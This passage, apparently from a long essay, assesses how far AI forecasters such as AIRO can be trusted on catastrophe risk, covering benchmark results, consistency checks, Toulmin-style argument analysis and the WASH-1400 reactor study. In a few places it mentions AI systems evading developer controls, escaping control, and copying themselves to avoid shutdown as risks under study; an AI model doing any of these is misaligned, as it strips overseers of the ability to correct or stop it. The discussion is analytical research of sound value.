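Epic objected that hospitals were supposed to tune the model before using it. But in October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that the company had overhauled it. Epic changed the definition of when sepsis begins, made the model depend less on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients first. The antibiotics mattered because a doctor who orders them often already suspects an infection. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Fahad Kamran and colleagues tested the original model using only the scores it gave before anyone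 had ordered a blood culture, and found that it ranked patients correctly just 53% of the time. So outsiders learned from the model's outputs alone that it was weak, and later much of the reason why. The first study had 2,552 cases of sepsis to work with, while AIRO's headline question has had none.

### Parity with superforecasters

The main evidence for AI forecasters comes from ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute also runs. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in past forecasting tournaments. Software generates some of the questions, called dataset questions, from published data on things like share prices, economic statistics and armed conflicts. The others, called market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One example is whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. AI systems forecast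 before the outcomes exist, so they can't have read the answers in training.

In October 2025 superforecasters were still ahead, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*). By July 2026 the gap had more or less closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. Seventeen submissions had passed superforecasters on a preliminary ranking that uses only dataset questions, where an AI gains a lot from looking up long runs of data.

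"Parity" here means that the test didn't detect a difference in accuracy between the AI systems and the superforecasters. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figures were between 14% and 16%, which is too high to rule out equal skill but doesn't prove it. The Forecasting Research Institute says that the results fit parity better than they fit an AI lead. It also warns that the superforecasters last gave forecasts in 2024. The AIs have answered different questions since then, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that grows less reliable over time. The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026.

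Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the matter, thinks the comparison is unfair to superforecasters. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, though they normally work in teams, which do better than individuals in trials. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes a survey in which one superforecaster objected that the organisers test several AI systems every two weeks, and "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". These are good objections to the claim that AI has overtaken the best human forecasting. They matter less to a reader of AIRO, who would welcome a forecaster about as good as one superforecaster working alone.

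More worryingly, some of the AIs may be copying. ForecastBench can show a system the current market price along with the question, and Good Judgment notes that forecasts from one earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had been shown. A system that repeats a good price gets a good score. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated whether any of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026 had beaten the price it was given. Of those with enough resolved questions to judge, 442 had done worse than the price. None had convincingly done better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests, since about 26 of 527 forecasters with nothing to add to the price would pass an ordinary 5% test by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest, so the superforecasters hadn't shown that they could beat the market either. Copying a well-informed crowd is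 a sensible way to forecast an election. But few people will tie up money until 2050 in a bet on a catastrophe that might leave nobody to pay out, so AIRO's models have no comparable price to copy.

The record also belongs to other systems, since none of those the Institute named in July is among AIRO's four models. Cassi's software breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. Astral Codex Ten puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind specialised systems of this kind. That gap is small at the present rate of progress, but AIRO's reputation for accuracy still rests partly on the results of other systems.

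### Winning the Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time. The Hindustan Times reports that other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Jeffrey Liang, a self-described polymath in Texas, built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat entries from four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

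In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander had reported in July that forecasters at Metaculus gave a bot a 15% chance of winning that Cup. He also warned that luck plays a large part because the Cup has only about fifty questions. Suppose one forecaster's Brier score is better than another's by 0.01 in the long run, and the difference between their scores on any single question typically varies by about 0.15. Over fifty questions, luck typically moves the average difference by about 0.02, twice the real advantage, so the better forecaster comes out ahead only about two times in three. It would take about 900 questions for the real advantage to be twice as large as the effect of luck.

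The standings have varied between Cups, as this would suggest. Preseen's AI came third in the spring Cup and didn't make the top five in the summer. When Alexander checked partway through the summer Cup, only two of the humans from the spring top ten were in the top ten again, along with two of the AIs. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter by a forecaster who works with Preseen, calls such successes more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions.

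Metaculus also runs a larger test that compares bots with a team of professional forecasters, and the professionals still won in the spring of 2026. The test had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, according to Metaculus. In Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the top ten bots' average scores ranged from 13.2 to 18.9, and the uncertainty interval around each score typically spanned about 8.5 points. This range is narrower than the typical interval for a single bot, so the order of the top ten is weak evidence of which is best. The evidence is enough to conclude that the best AI systems are close to very good human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months.

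### Too few catastrophes to score

For rare events, the number of questions matters even more. Suppose an AI says that each of many unrelated disasters has a 0.5% chance of happening, and a sceptic suspects the true rate is 2%. If the sceptic is right, the chance that none of n disasters happens is 0.98 to the power n. This falls below 5%, the usual standard for ruling something out, when n reaches 149. So it would take 149 independent forecasts without a disaster to rule out the sceptic's rate.

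But if the AI is right and the true rate is 0.5%, the chance of at least one disaster in 149 forecasts is 1 − 0.995¹⁴⁹, or about 53%, so an excellent forecaster would fail the test about half the time. The sceptic could use a longer series and allow for one or two disasters, but independent forecasts are scarce. Forecasts of 149 bank failures in the same year aren't independent, because one financial crisis could cause dozens of them. In September 2026, AIRO's forecast of an AI catastrophe within twelve months was 0.01%. Even ruling out a rate ten times as high would take nearly 3,000 independent years.

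In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that ordinary scores can hardly detect forecasters who exaggerate rare risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast. F always reports it. G does too, except that G never reports less than 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F and G would each have to make about a trillion forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score. With a logarithmic score, which punishes confident mistakes more severely, they would each need about a hundred million.

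These numbers are so large partly because F and G answer different questions, and luck in the questions affects their scores far more than the tiny difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, and the number of questions needed would fall from a trillion to roughly 80,000. Only about 800 of those would concern rare events, and testers could drop the rest. Exaggeration of rare risks is therefore detectable in principle. Testers would need many hundreds of questions about unlikely events, which AI systems can answer without fatigue or extra pay. Existing contests have few such questions, so a good rank in them is almost no evidence about whether a forecaster's 1% should have been 0.01%.

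Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that the penalties are lopsided. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens gets an infinite penalty, while one who gives 1% to something that almost never happens loses very little. A forecaster unsure whether a risk is 0.01% or 1% therefore has a reason to lean towards the higher figure. It is unclear whether AI models have learned to do this, but developers who select systems for high scores would be unlikely to notice.

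### From elections to the end of the century

A forecaster with a good record on elections and oil prices may or may not be reliable on unfamiliar questions, and Alexander has described his difficulty in deciding. He asked two AI forecasters, from the companies FutureSearch and Preseen, for the probability of a US-China treaty that would slow down AI and use cryptography to verify what data centres were doing. They gave 1% and 2.2%. People in Alexander's movement had been putting money and energy into getting such a treaty. He decided that the question was outside what AI forecasters are good at, and admitted it was "a bad look" to reject them the first time their forecasts conflicted with his worldview.

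He may well be right about the treaty. But he had also asked both systems whether a new project would halve the number of common colds in America by 2040. They answered 7% and 8.8%, and he was pleased that a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. That question is also about something unprecedented, fourteen years ahead, and nobody has tested AI forecasters on many questions like it. If that lack of testing is a reason to ignore the answer about the treaty, it is nearly as good a reason to ignore the answer about colds. Readers who want to discount forecasts on some kinds of question should decide which kinds before they see the forecasts.

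Alexander's better argument is that superforecasters have a poor record on AI itself, and AI experts have done better. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with eighteen months of results. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd predicted that AI systems would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was more optimistic than most forecasts, but AI systems scored 94% by September. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median guess for when AI would solve something like a Millennium Problem was about 2054. An AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians have yet to formally confirm the result.

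Not every forecast was too low. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for one programming test was 88%, and the actual result was 81%. Most forecasters also correctly expected little effect on employment or economic growth so far, according to Todd. The forecasts that were too low may share a single error, as some experts suspect. Assuming in 2024 that progress would continue at its older, slower rate would have made forecasters wrong about mathematics, programming and revenue. This matters to AIRO because a model that makes the same assumption will carry it into every forecast that depends on the speed of AI progress, including the forecast of an AI catastrophe.

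Conditional questions, which ask how likely one thing is if another happens, raise further problems. AIRO's launch paper includes preliminary forecasts of the risk under different policies. But Astral Codex Ten reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about 2025, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Governments also want to know what a policy would cause, and even a correct conditional forecast may not show this. If countries tend to regulate AI after a frightening accident, the risk of catastrophe may be higher in futures with regulation even though the regulation lowers it. The Institute has been studying this problem with Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing, and see what difference it makes.

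There is hardly any evidence on long-range forecasts. Astral Codex Ten mentions a single encouraging study of forecasts over twenty-five years, but its forecasters were human.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that no track record, however long, could support a probability of extinction from AI. Forecasters usually get a probability either from the frequency of similar events or from a tested theory, and there is neither for extinction from AI. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths as comparisons, but in their view none of these is evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A forecaster who has called many elections correctly and then announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year shouldn't convince anyone, because there is no reason to expect the skill to carry over. Narayanan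 and Kapoor don't object to numerical forecasts in general, as they added when they reposted the essay in 2026 as AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, and Narayanan advises the Institute's panel of human experts.

This is a strong argument against treating 6% as a measurement, but it doesn't show that the risk is low, and it applies equally to a confident forecast of 0.01%. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree. AIRO's headline event has closer precedents than extinction does, since pandemics have killed a tenth of the people in large regions, and its smaller events have closer precedents still.

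The Forecasting Research Institute defends AIRO mainly by citing ForecastBench. It says that parity on ForecastBench gives "some basis" for believing that AI forecasting may now be the best available. It also values AI models' ability to answer many more questions than people would tolerate, and to revise their answers as events unfold. Those questions cover periods as short as six months and harms much smaller than a global catastrophe, such as those from cyberattacks, human-caused epidemics, and AI systems that act against their developers' intentions. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) mentions thresholds as low as a thousand lives or a billion pounds. Forecasts of these harms will build up a track record within a few years.

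How useful that record is for judging forecasts of a global catastrophe depends on whether the catastrophe would have the same causes as the events in the record. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids, even though no one has seen one hit, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand how frequency falls with size. Narayanan and Kapoor use this example to show what the study of AI risk lacks. AIRO's thresholds combine deaths, illness and money, so 100,000 deaths are equivalent to $220 billion of damage. A model could forecast such losses very well because it predicts online fraud accurately, yet be unable to predict how an AI might escape control. Its record on incidents in which AI systems evade their developers' controls would be a better guide, but even a good record on small escapes would not show how often they grow into large ones.

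### Tests that need no outcomes

We can check whether AIRO's forecasts contradict each other without waiting until 2050. If two answers can't both be right, at least one is wrong, even if no human is good enough to tell which. Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed tests of this kind in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). They found that a chess engine stronger than any human sometimes gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 predicted that sporting records would sometimes get worse over time, which is impossible. An AI judge granted bail to a defendant only after the researchers added a felony to his criminal record.

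Several of these tests suit a forecast of catastrophe. The probabilities that it will happen and that it won't must add up to 100%. A catastrophe can't be less likely by 2100 than by 2050, and one caused by AI can't be more likely than one from any cause. The answer also shouldn't change if the question says "800 million people" in place of "10% of the world's population". Asking each version in a separate conversation is best, because a model that can see its earlier answer could subtract it from 100.

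The Forecasting Research Institute gave these medians for 10 September 2026:

| Global catastrophe | AI as proximate cause | Any cause |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| By the end of 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| By the end of 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
| By the end of 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

Both columns rise with time, and the AI figure is always the lower of the two, so AIRO passes. If all four models' estimates follow these orderings, their medians must too, so a failure would have shown that at least one model's estimates were inconsistent. But a pass doesn't show that every model's estimates are consistent, because the medians can be in the right order even when one model's estimates are not.

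Sums are different because medians need not add up, even when every forecaster is consistent. Suppose three models put the risk from AI at 1%, 5% and 5%, and the risk from other causes alone at 5%, 1% and 5%. Each model's figures add up, to totals of 6%, 6% and 10%, but the medians are 5% for AI, 5% for other causes and 6% for the total. So subtracting AIRO's 6% for AI from its 8.5% total doesn't show that it puts the risk from everything else at 2.5%. Checking sums requires each model's separate forecasts.

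The table's yearly risk from any cause becomes eight times as high from September 2027, which is odd but breaks no rule of logic. The risk is 0.04% in the first twelve months, then about 1.06 percentage points over the next three years and four months, or 0.32 points a year. More capable AI could explain part of the jump, but AI accounts for less than half of the later figure. Even allowing for the trouble with subtracting medians, the forecasts seem to imply that wars, natural pandemics and other old dangers will also become several times as likely after the first year. There may be a good reason for this, or the models may produce a tiny number when the question says "within 12 months" and a larger one when it says "by 2030". Asking for forecasts over 18, 24 and 36 months would help to show which explanation is right, and anyone with access to the models could do it.

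AIRO also asks how the risk depends on the pace of AI progress. Each model forecasts the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index in six months' time and then reconsiders the risk on the assumption that progress turns out faster or slower. When the models assumed a score that they gave only a 25% chance of being exceeded, their forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. Applied to the median, this would take 0.47% to about 0.67%. A consistent forecaster has to pay for such an increase elsewhere. Scores above and below the median are equally likely by definition, so the overall risk must be the average of the risks in the two cases:

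*P(catastrophe) = ½ × P(catastrophe | faster) + ½ × P(catastrophe | slower)*

If a model forecast 0.67% for faster progress as a whole, it would have to forecast about 0.27% for slower progress to keep its overall forecast at 0.47%. Raising the forecast for faster progress while leaving the one for slower progress at 0.47% would be inconsistent. The published factor is for one particular score, so it can't show whether a model's forecasts are consistent, but a few more numbers from each model would. The median forecast for the index itself, 176 on 10 March 2027, will also be easy to check. If the score is well above that, the models will have underestimated AI progress, as others did before them, and by their own estimates their figure for 2030 will have been too low.

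Daniel Paleka and colleagues developed these tests further in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), which measures a contradiction by how much money a trader could make from it. If a forecaster gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning, a trader can sell it a ticket on each for 60 cents, with each ticket paying a dollar if that candidate wins. The trader collects $1.20, pays out at most $1, and keeps at least 20 cents. Across a range of AI forecasters, those that contradicted themselves less also tended to have better Brier scores. This is useful because consistency can be checked before the outcomes are known. But the study used ordinary events, and the link could be weaker for questions about 2100.

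Repeated questions and comparisons between forecasters can show how firm an estimate is. Harford's column gives AIRO's figure for an AI catastrophe by 2050 as less than 5%, while the launch post gives 6%. The dashboard updates regularly, so the models may have had new information, or their answers may simply vary by a point or so. Running the same models several times on the same day would show how much variation to expect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes similar questions put to the Institute's human panel in May and June 2026. The experts gave 2% for an AI catastrophe by 2050 and 4.2% for a catastrophe from any cause. AIRO's figures are 4 points higher for AI and 4.3 points higher overall, so the gap seems to be almost entirely about AI. This narrows down what needs to be resolved, but it doesn't show which estimate is right.

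Consistency can't settle that either, because forecasts ten times lower would pass the same tests. Dividing every figure in AIRO's table by ten would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050 to 0.6%. The figures in each column would still rise with time, an AI catastrophe would still be less likely than a catastrophe from all causes combined, and faster progress could still raise the risk by a factor of 1.42.

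## The parts of an argument and what makes its conclusion checkable

To decide whether a risk is closer to 6% or 0.6%, a reader needs an argument and a way to break it into parts. The British philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed such a method in 1958, and argument theorists still use it. His best-known example, reproduced in *Evaluating Arguments Based On Toulmin's Scheme*, is about a man called Harry.

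The claim is that Harry is a British subject. The datum, the fact that supports it, is that he was born in Bermuda. The warrant, the rule that connects the two, is that a man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject. The backing for this rule is the law on nationality. Since the rule has exceptions, the claim needs a qualifier, here "presumably". The exceptions are rebuttals. For instance, Harry's parents might both have been foreigners, or he might have become an American.

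People rarely state all of these parts. *Toulmin's Warrants* (2002) presents them as answers to a challenger. If the challenger asks why anyone should think Harry is British, the answer is that Harry was born in Bermuda. If he asks why that matters, the answer is the rule that people born in Bermuda are generally British. If he asks why he should accept the rule, the answer is the law that establishes it.

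The datum and the warrant are both premises, but it helps to distinguish them because people can accept one and not the other. Two readers may both accept that AI systems have got better at programming every year since 2022, while only one accepts that such trends usually last another ten years. Looking up more test scores won't settle their disagreement. Often, though, a reader has to guess what the warrant is, and *Toulmin's Problematic Notion of Warrant* argues that it is wrong to label a statement in a written argument as the warrant. Anyone who labels the parts of a forecast is therefore offering one reading of it, which the forecaster could reject.

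In a forecast the qualifier is a number, which asks far more of the argument than "presumably" does.

### Questions for an expert

Sometimes the only datum supporting a claim is that an expert asserted it. The philosopher Douglas Walton treated this as a standard form of argument, in which a source is an expert in a field and asserts something in that field, so the assertion is plausibly true. He attached six questions to it: how credible the source is as an expert, whether the claim is in the source's field, what exactly the source asserted, whether the source is personally reliable, whether other experts agree, and what evidence the assertion is based on.

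It is surprisingly hard to say what the source of AIRO's 6% asserted, since possibly none of the four models produced that figure. A reader can never tell from an estimate alone what evidence supports it.

Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, thinks it is better to question experts than to decide whether to trust them. He complains that people who appeal to experts very often don't name them, so nobody can trace what the experts said. He also warns that the halo around experts makes laypeople feel presumptuous for questioning them. In one of the computer models of argument he discusses, some questions defeat an argument if they go unanswered, while others count only if the questioner has evidence. This distinction is sensible. A listener should be able to ask what a forecast is based on without first showing that it has no basis, but shouldn't be able to defeat the forecast just by asking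 whether the forecaster is a liar.

Suspending the argument whenever a question goes unanswered is too strict for AIRO, however, because even an unexplained estimate can be some evidence.

Walton also uses the philosopher John Pollock's distinction between two ways of attacking an argument. A rebutter gives a reason to think the conclusion is false, while an undercutter breaks the link between the argument's reason and its conclusion. For example, the fact that an object looks red is a reason to think it is red. Learning that a red lamp is shining on it undercuts this reason, because objects of other colours also look red under a red lamp, but the object may still be red.

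### Finding the premises that nobody stated

Logicians call an argument with an unstated premise an enthymeme. One way to find the premise is to compare the argument with the common pattern it follows, which theorists call a scheme. *Diagramming, Argumentation Schemes And Critical Questions* (2002) uses the appeal to expert opinion as its example. "AIRO's models put the risk at about 6%, so it is about 6%" is an appeal of this kind. Comparing it with the full scheme reveals an unstated premise, that the models are experts on global catastrophes.

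When no pattern fits, a reader can work out how the stated premises could be true and the conclusion false. For example, someone might argue that there probably won't be a vaccine against colds by 2040 because researchers have been trying and failing to make one for fifty years. Even if the premise is true, the conclusion could be false if a new technique had just made such vaccines much easier to design. The argument therefore assumes that no such technique exists or is likely to arrive soon, which is worth investigating.

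A useful reconstruction of an argument supplies a missing premise that the arguer would accept and someone else could test. Critics are often tempted to supply one that is too strong. They might say the vaccine argument assumes that whatever has failed for fifty years will always fail. That premise is easy to refute, since people tried to fly for much longer than that before they succeeded, but the argument doesn't need it. The premise "if researchers have failed for fifty years, there will probably be no vaccine by 2040" isn't useful either, because it only repeats the argument.

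### A 7% chance of halving colds

FutureSearch's forecast about the common cold came with far more than a bare estimate. The project that prompted Alexander's question is Intercept, which some Silicon Valley philanthropists started in order to end respiratory infections. In five minutes and for $8, FutureSearch's system supported its 7% with four reasons and 212 sources. The reasons were the difficulty of the biology, Intercept's tight timetable, doubts about whether people would adopt the remedies, and the trouble of measuring the result. Here are its main parts under Toulmin's labels:

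| What the forecast contains | Part | How a reader could check it |
|---|---|---|
| US respiratory infections halve by 2040 | Claim | Settle what to count |
| 7% | Qualifier | No calculation to repeat |
| Over 200 viruses cause colds, and fifty years of vaccine work have failed | Datum | Look it up |
| Intercept expects commercial products in five to seven years or more, and has under $500 million | Datum | Look it up |
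| A 2025 trial of germicidal ultraviolet light found no significant fall in infections | Datum | Read the trial |
| $500 million is probably far too little | Judgement drawn from a datum | Compare the cost of similar programmes |
| Few people will use a nasal spray regularly against a mild illness | Judgement | Look for studies of similar products |
| Success requires a chain of things to go right together | Warrant | Ask whether each is really necessary |
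| "Without transformative AI acceleration" | Rebuttal | No probability given |

There is no general backing in the answer, such as a record of how often projects this ambitious succeed.

The data are easy to look up, and some are worth looking up. A reader who finds the ultraviolet trial can see how many people took part, which matters because a small trial can miss a real benefit. The judgements are harder to check. A drug developer and an economist could agree on every cost in the budget and still disagree about whether $500 million is enough, because that depends on how much of the work other people would pay for.

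Having the reasons lets a reader find problems that can't be seen from the number alone. If Intercept's timetable means products will be on sale in five to seven years, they would arrive between 2031 and 2033, with trials and regulatory approval already complete. That leaves at least seven years before 2040 for people to start using them. The forecast may therefore count the same delay twice, because it lists trials and approval among the steps still to come before 2040. Intercept's timetable and budget also matter less if somebody else could halve the rate of colds, which the question allows.

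The chain of requirements is doubtful too, because vaccines, sprays and clean air are partly alternatives, and if one failed the others could still work. The great variety of cold viruses, for example, is a serious obstacle to a vaccine but much less of one to cleaning the air. FutureSearch's system noted that America has no routine national count of colds and that the pandemic distorted the figures from 2020 onwards. This makes it less likely that anyone could *prove* that colds had halved, but it doesn't affect whether they will halve.

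The remark about AI may matter most. A reader who thinks AI will probably transform medicine before 2040 needs to know whether the 7% already allows for that. If it does, much of the 7% could come from futures in which AI transforms medicine. If it doesn't, the reader should raise the estimate.

None of this shows that 7% is wrong. But nobody could derive that number from the reasons, because they don't include probabilities. Four hurdles that each have a just over 51% chance of being cleared would give about 7%, as would one with a 20% chance and three with 70%, but the same text could plausibly introduce a forecast of 2% or 15%. A reader who corrects the mistake about the timetable therefore knows that the estimate should rise but can't tell by how much.

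Preseen's system and a human superforecaster gave similar answers, 8.8% and 5–10%, but these don't solve this problem. They are decent evidence that a competent forecaster who looks into the question will arrive at a fairly low number, provided the three forecasters didn't all rely on the same articles. The human's answer depended on an ambiguity in the wording, so the three may even have answered different questions. And a reader who has found a possible mistake in FutureSearch's reasoning can't tell from the 8.8% whether Preseen's system made the same mistake.

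### What a checker needs

A checker needs six things to find out whether the support for a conclusion holds. The claim must be precise and its premises stated, so that she knows what the conclusion is and what it rests on. The sources must be traceable so that she can find out whether the premises are true, and the inference must be repeatable so that she can find out whether the conclusion follows from them. She also needs to know what result would count against the claim, or she won't recognise it if she finds it. Finally, the checking must be possible with the time and money she has.

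We can test whether all six are necessary by taking an argument that meets them and spoiling one at a time. In a hypothetical example, a city plans to put air filters in its schools, and its health office forecasts that pupils will catch 20% fewer colds next winter. A named survey shows that pupils catch half of their colds in classrooms, a named trial shows that filters prevent 40% of those, and half of 40% is 20%. The argument takes an afternoon to check, and the office promises to withdraw the claim if colds fall by less than 10% compared with similar schools without filters.

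Suppose the office had said only that "colds will fall by 20%". If every pupil goes from five colds a winter to four, the number of colds has fallen by 20%, but the number of pupils who catch one hasn't changed. Two checkers could confirm every source, repeat the sum, look at the same school records and reach opposite verdicts. Alexander says a forecaster has to ask first whether "colds" means the number of colds or the number of people who catch them.

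A checker can confirm everything on the page and still miss an unstated premise. For example, the office might have assumed that teachers would open the windows as often as before. If teachers shut the windows once the filters are running, the forecast will be too high even though both published figures and the multiplication are correct.

If the office had attributed the 40% to "a recent trial" without naming it, the claim would be just as precise and the arithmetic just as easy to repeat, but nobody could check whether the trial existed. FutureSearch's summary similarly reports that experts in late 2025 didn't expect a cold vaccine within five years, without naming the experts. A reader would have to look for their names in the 212 sources, which may not include them.

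The office might instead have published the survey and the trial and then announced a fall of 12%, "taking all factors into account". Readers could then inspect every premise, but nobody could derive the 12% from them. FutureSearch's 7% likewise can't be derived from its stated premises.

Without the promise to withdraw the claim, the office could explain away any result, even if its sources and arithmetic were correct. It could credit the filters if colds fell and blame an unusually bad winter if they didn't. A forecaster who gives a probability such as 7% instead has to name results that would count against a premise, such as a successful large trial of a cold vaccine in 2030.

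Finally, the survey might rest on 60,000 handwritten absence notes, all of them available to anyone who visits the city archive. Nothing is hidden, but nobody will read them. FutureSearch's 212 sources would take about seven hours at two minutes each, for an answer that took five minutes to produce. Whether that is bearable depends on who is checking and why. It is too much for a blogger who is curious about colds and very little for a foundation about to spend $500 million. (A formal proof, which a computer can check line by line, makes the cost tiny, but forecasts don't come as proofs.)

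A checkable argument can still be wrong, and it can meet all six conditions even if its author has overlooked something. Engineers who estimate the risk of nuclear accidents have had to deal with such omissions for fifty years.

### A reactor study nearly a foot thick

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission began a study of the chance and consequences of a serious accident at a nuclear power plant. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led a team of more than fifty people. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over reactor regulation, published the work in October 1975 as the Reactor Safety Study, usually known by its document number, WASH-1400.

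The team used event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with a mishap, such as a burst pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. A fault tree starts with the failure of a system and works backwards to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it. Bartel (2016) recounts in *WASH-1400* that previous official studies had given alarming consequences without realistic probabilities. The team's study did give probabilities, and the press release put the chance that an accident would kill a given person living near a plant at one in five billion per year.

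Congressman Morris Udall complained that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty, and in 1977 the NRC asked seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) praised the method as sound and recommended that the NRC use it more widely. One of the seven, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could show with much confidence that meltdowns were very rare. The group couldn't tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that its margins of error were too narrow, and thought them "greatly understated" in general. The data were often sparse, some of the statistical methods were wrong, and the study's team had no good way to account for a single cause, such as a fire, disabling several safety systems at once.

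Lewis and colleagues also called the study inscrutable. Its reasoning was supposed to be set out in a main report and eleven appendices, which together were nearly a foot thick. There was no index, and a reader looking for how the team had handled a subject could go from the main report to one appendix and then another without finding a full answer. About thirty pages on common causes appeared twice, word for word, without warning. Lewis and colleagues thought that a serious colleague should be able to reproduce a calculation without undue hardship, though they added in a footnote that "just what hardship is due a reader is debatable". The study's inscrutability had crippled many attempts at peer review. Most of the people competent to review it also worked in the reactor industry, the time for comments on the draft was short, and the team had evaded or ignored some good criticisms.

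One calculation that they did manage to follow concerned a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975. The last four of the reactor's eleven relief valves failed after five and a half hours. Had they failed sooner, when the reactor was hotter, the danger would have been greater, so the team worked out how likely that was. It assumed that valves fail at random at a constant rate, with an average life of five and a half hours, which gives

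*P(failure before 5½ hours) = 1 − e^(−5.5/5.5) = 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%*

Anyone can repeat this calculation, but it is worthless. The team took the average time to failure from the single case it was analysing, so the answer would have been 63% whether the valves had lasted ten minutes or a week. The team also assumed that the valves failed at random, but they failed because the shared tank that supplied their compressed air was empty. In Pollock's terms, the empty tank is an undercutter, because it removes the reason for saying 63% without showing that the valves could not have failed earlier. Lewis and colleagues compared the calculation to giving a car that has done 250 miles on a tank of petrol about one chance in seven of doing 500 on the next. The mistake is in the warrant, and a reader could find it only because the team had written down its assumption about random failure.

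The NRC responded in January 1979 with a policy statement, enclosed in a letter from Lewis (1979), a lawyer on its staff with the same surname as the chairman. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's Executive Summary, the reassuring and widely read part that compared reactors with other dangers. It accepted that peer review had been inadequate and no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable. But it told its staff to keep using the parts of the study that had good enough data, and it supported wider use of the method. A survey of the staff's past work found many mentions of the study but only three uses that needed reconsidering.

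On 28 March 1979, about two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a pump failed and a valve stuck open, letting cooling water escape. WASH-1400 had identified small coolant leaks as a much more important danger than people had thought, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities didn't reflect this. The branches of the tree were still useful after the NRC had stopped believing the figure of one in five billion, which would have been no use on its own.

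Later reviewers could keep arguing about the study's parts. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* estimated that the study had most likely overstated the average risk by a factor of 12 and made its error bars too small by a factor of 13. In 1989 the NRC published a draft study of five plants that updated and extended the work. According to Bartel, Robert Budnitz, who had sat on the 1978 review, said decades later that the original study's accident frequencies had turned out "more or less right".

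### Looking for cruxes

WASH-1400 had too many details for most reviewers to check. Reviewers can reduce this work by looking for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would substantially change someone's estimate. If a reader would put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 6% regardless of the price of computer chips, there is no point in arguing with her about that price.

The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, described by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, was a search for cruxes, questions whose answers might change participants' minds about the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100. In the spring of 2023, the researchers recruited eleven sceptics and eleven people concerned about the risk. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and everyone else was a domain expert. Over eight weeks, the participants read background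 material, argued online and by video, and proposed questions, mostly ones that would be answered by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. At the end, the sceptics put the risk at 0.12% and the concerned experts put it at 20%.

The sceptics had begun at 0.10% and the concerned group at 25%, so the two groups moved slightly towards each other. Many participants didn't attribute even that small shift to the arguments. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would become more worried if this happened, and the concerned group would be reassured if it didn't. Yet answering one of the top questions would close only about 5% of the gap on average, or 1.2 percentage points out of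 22.7 for a typical pair.

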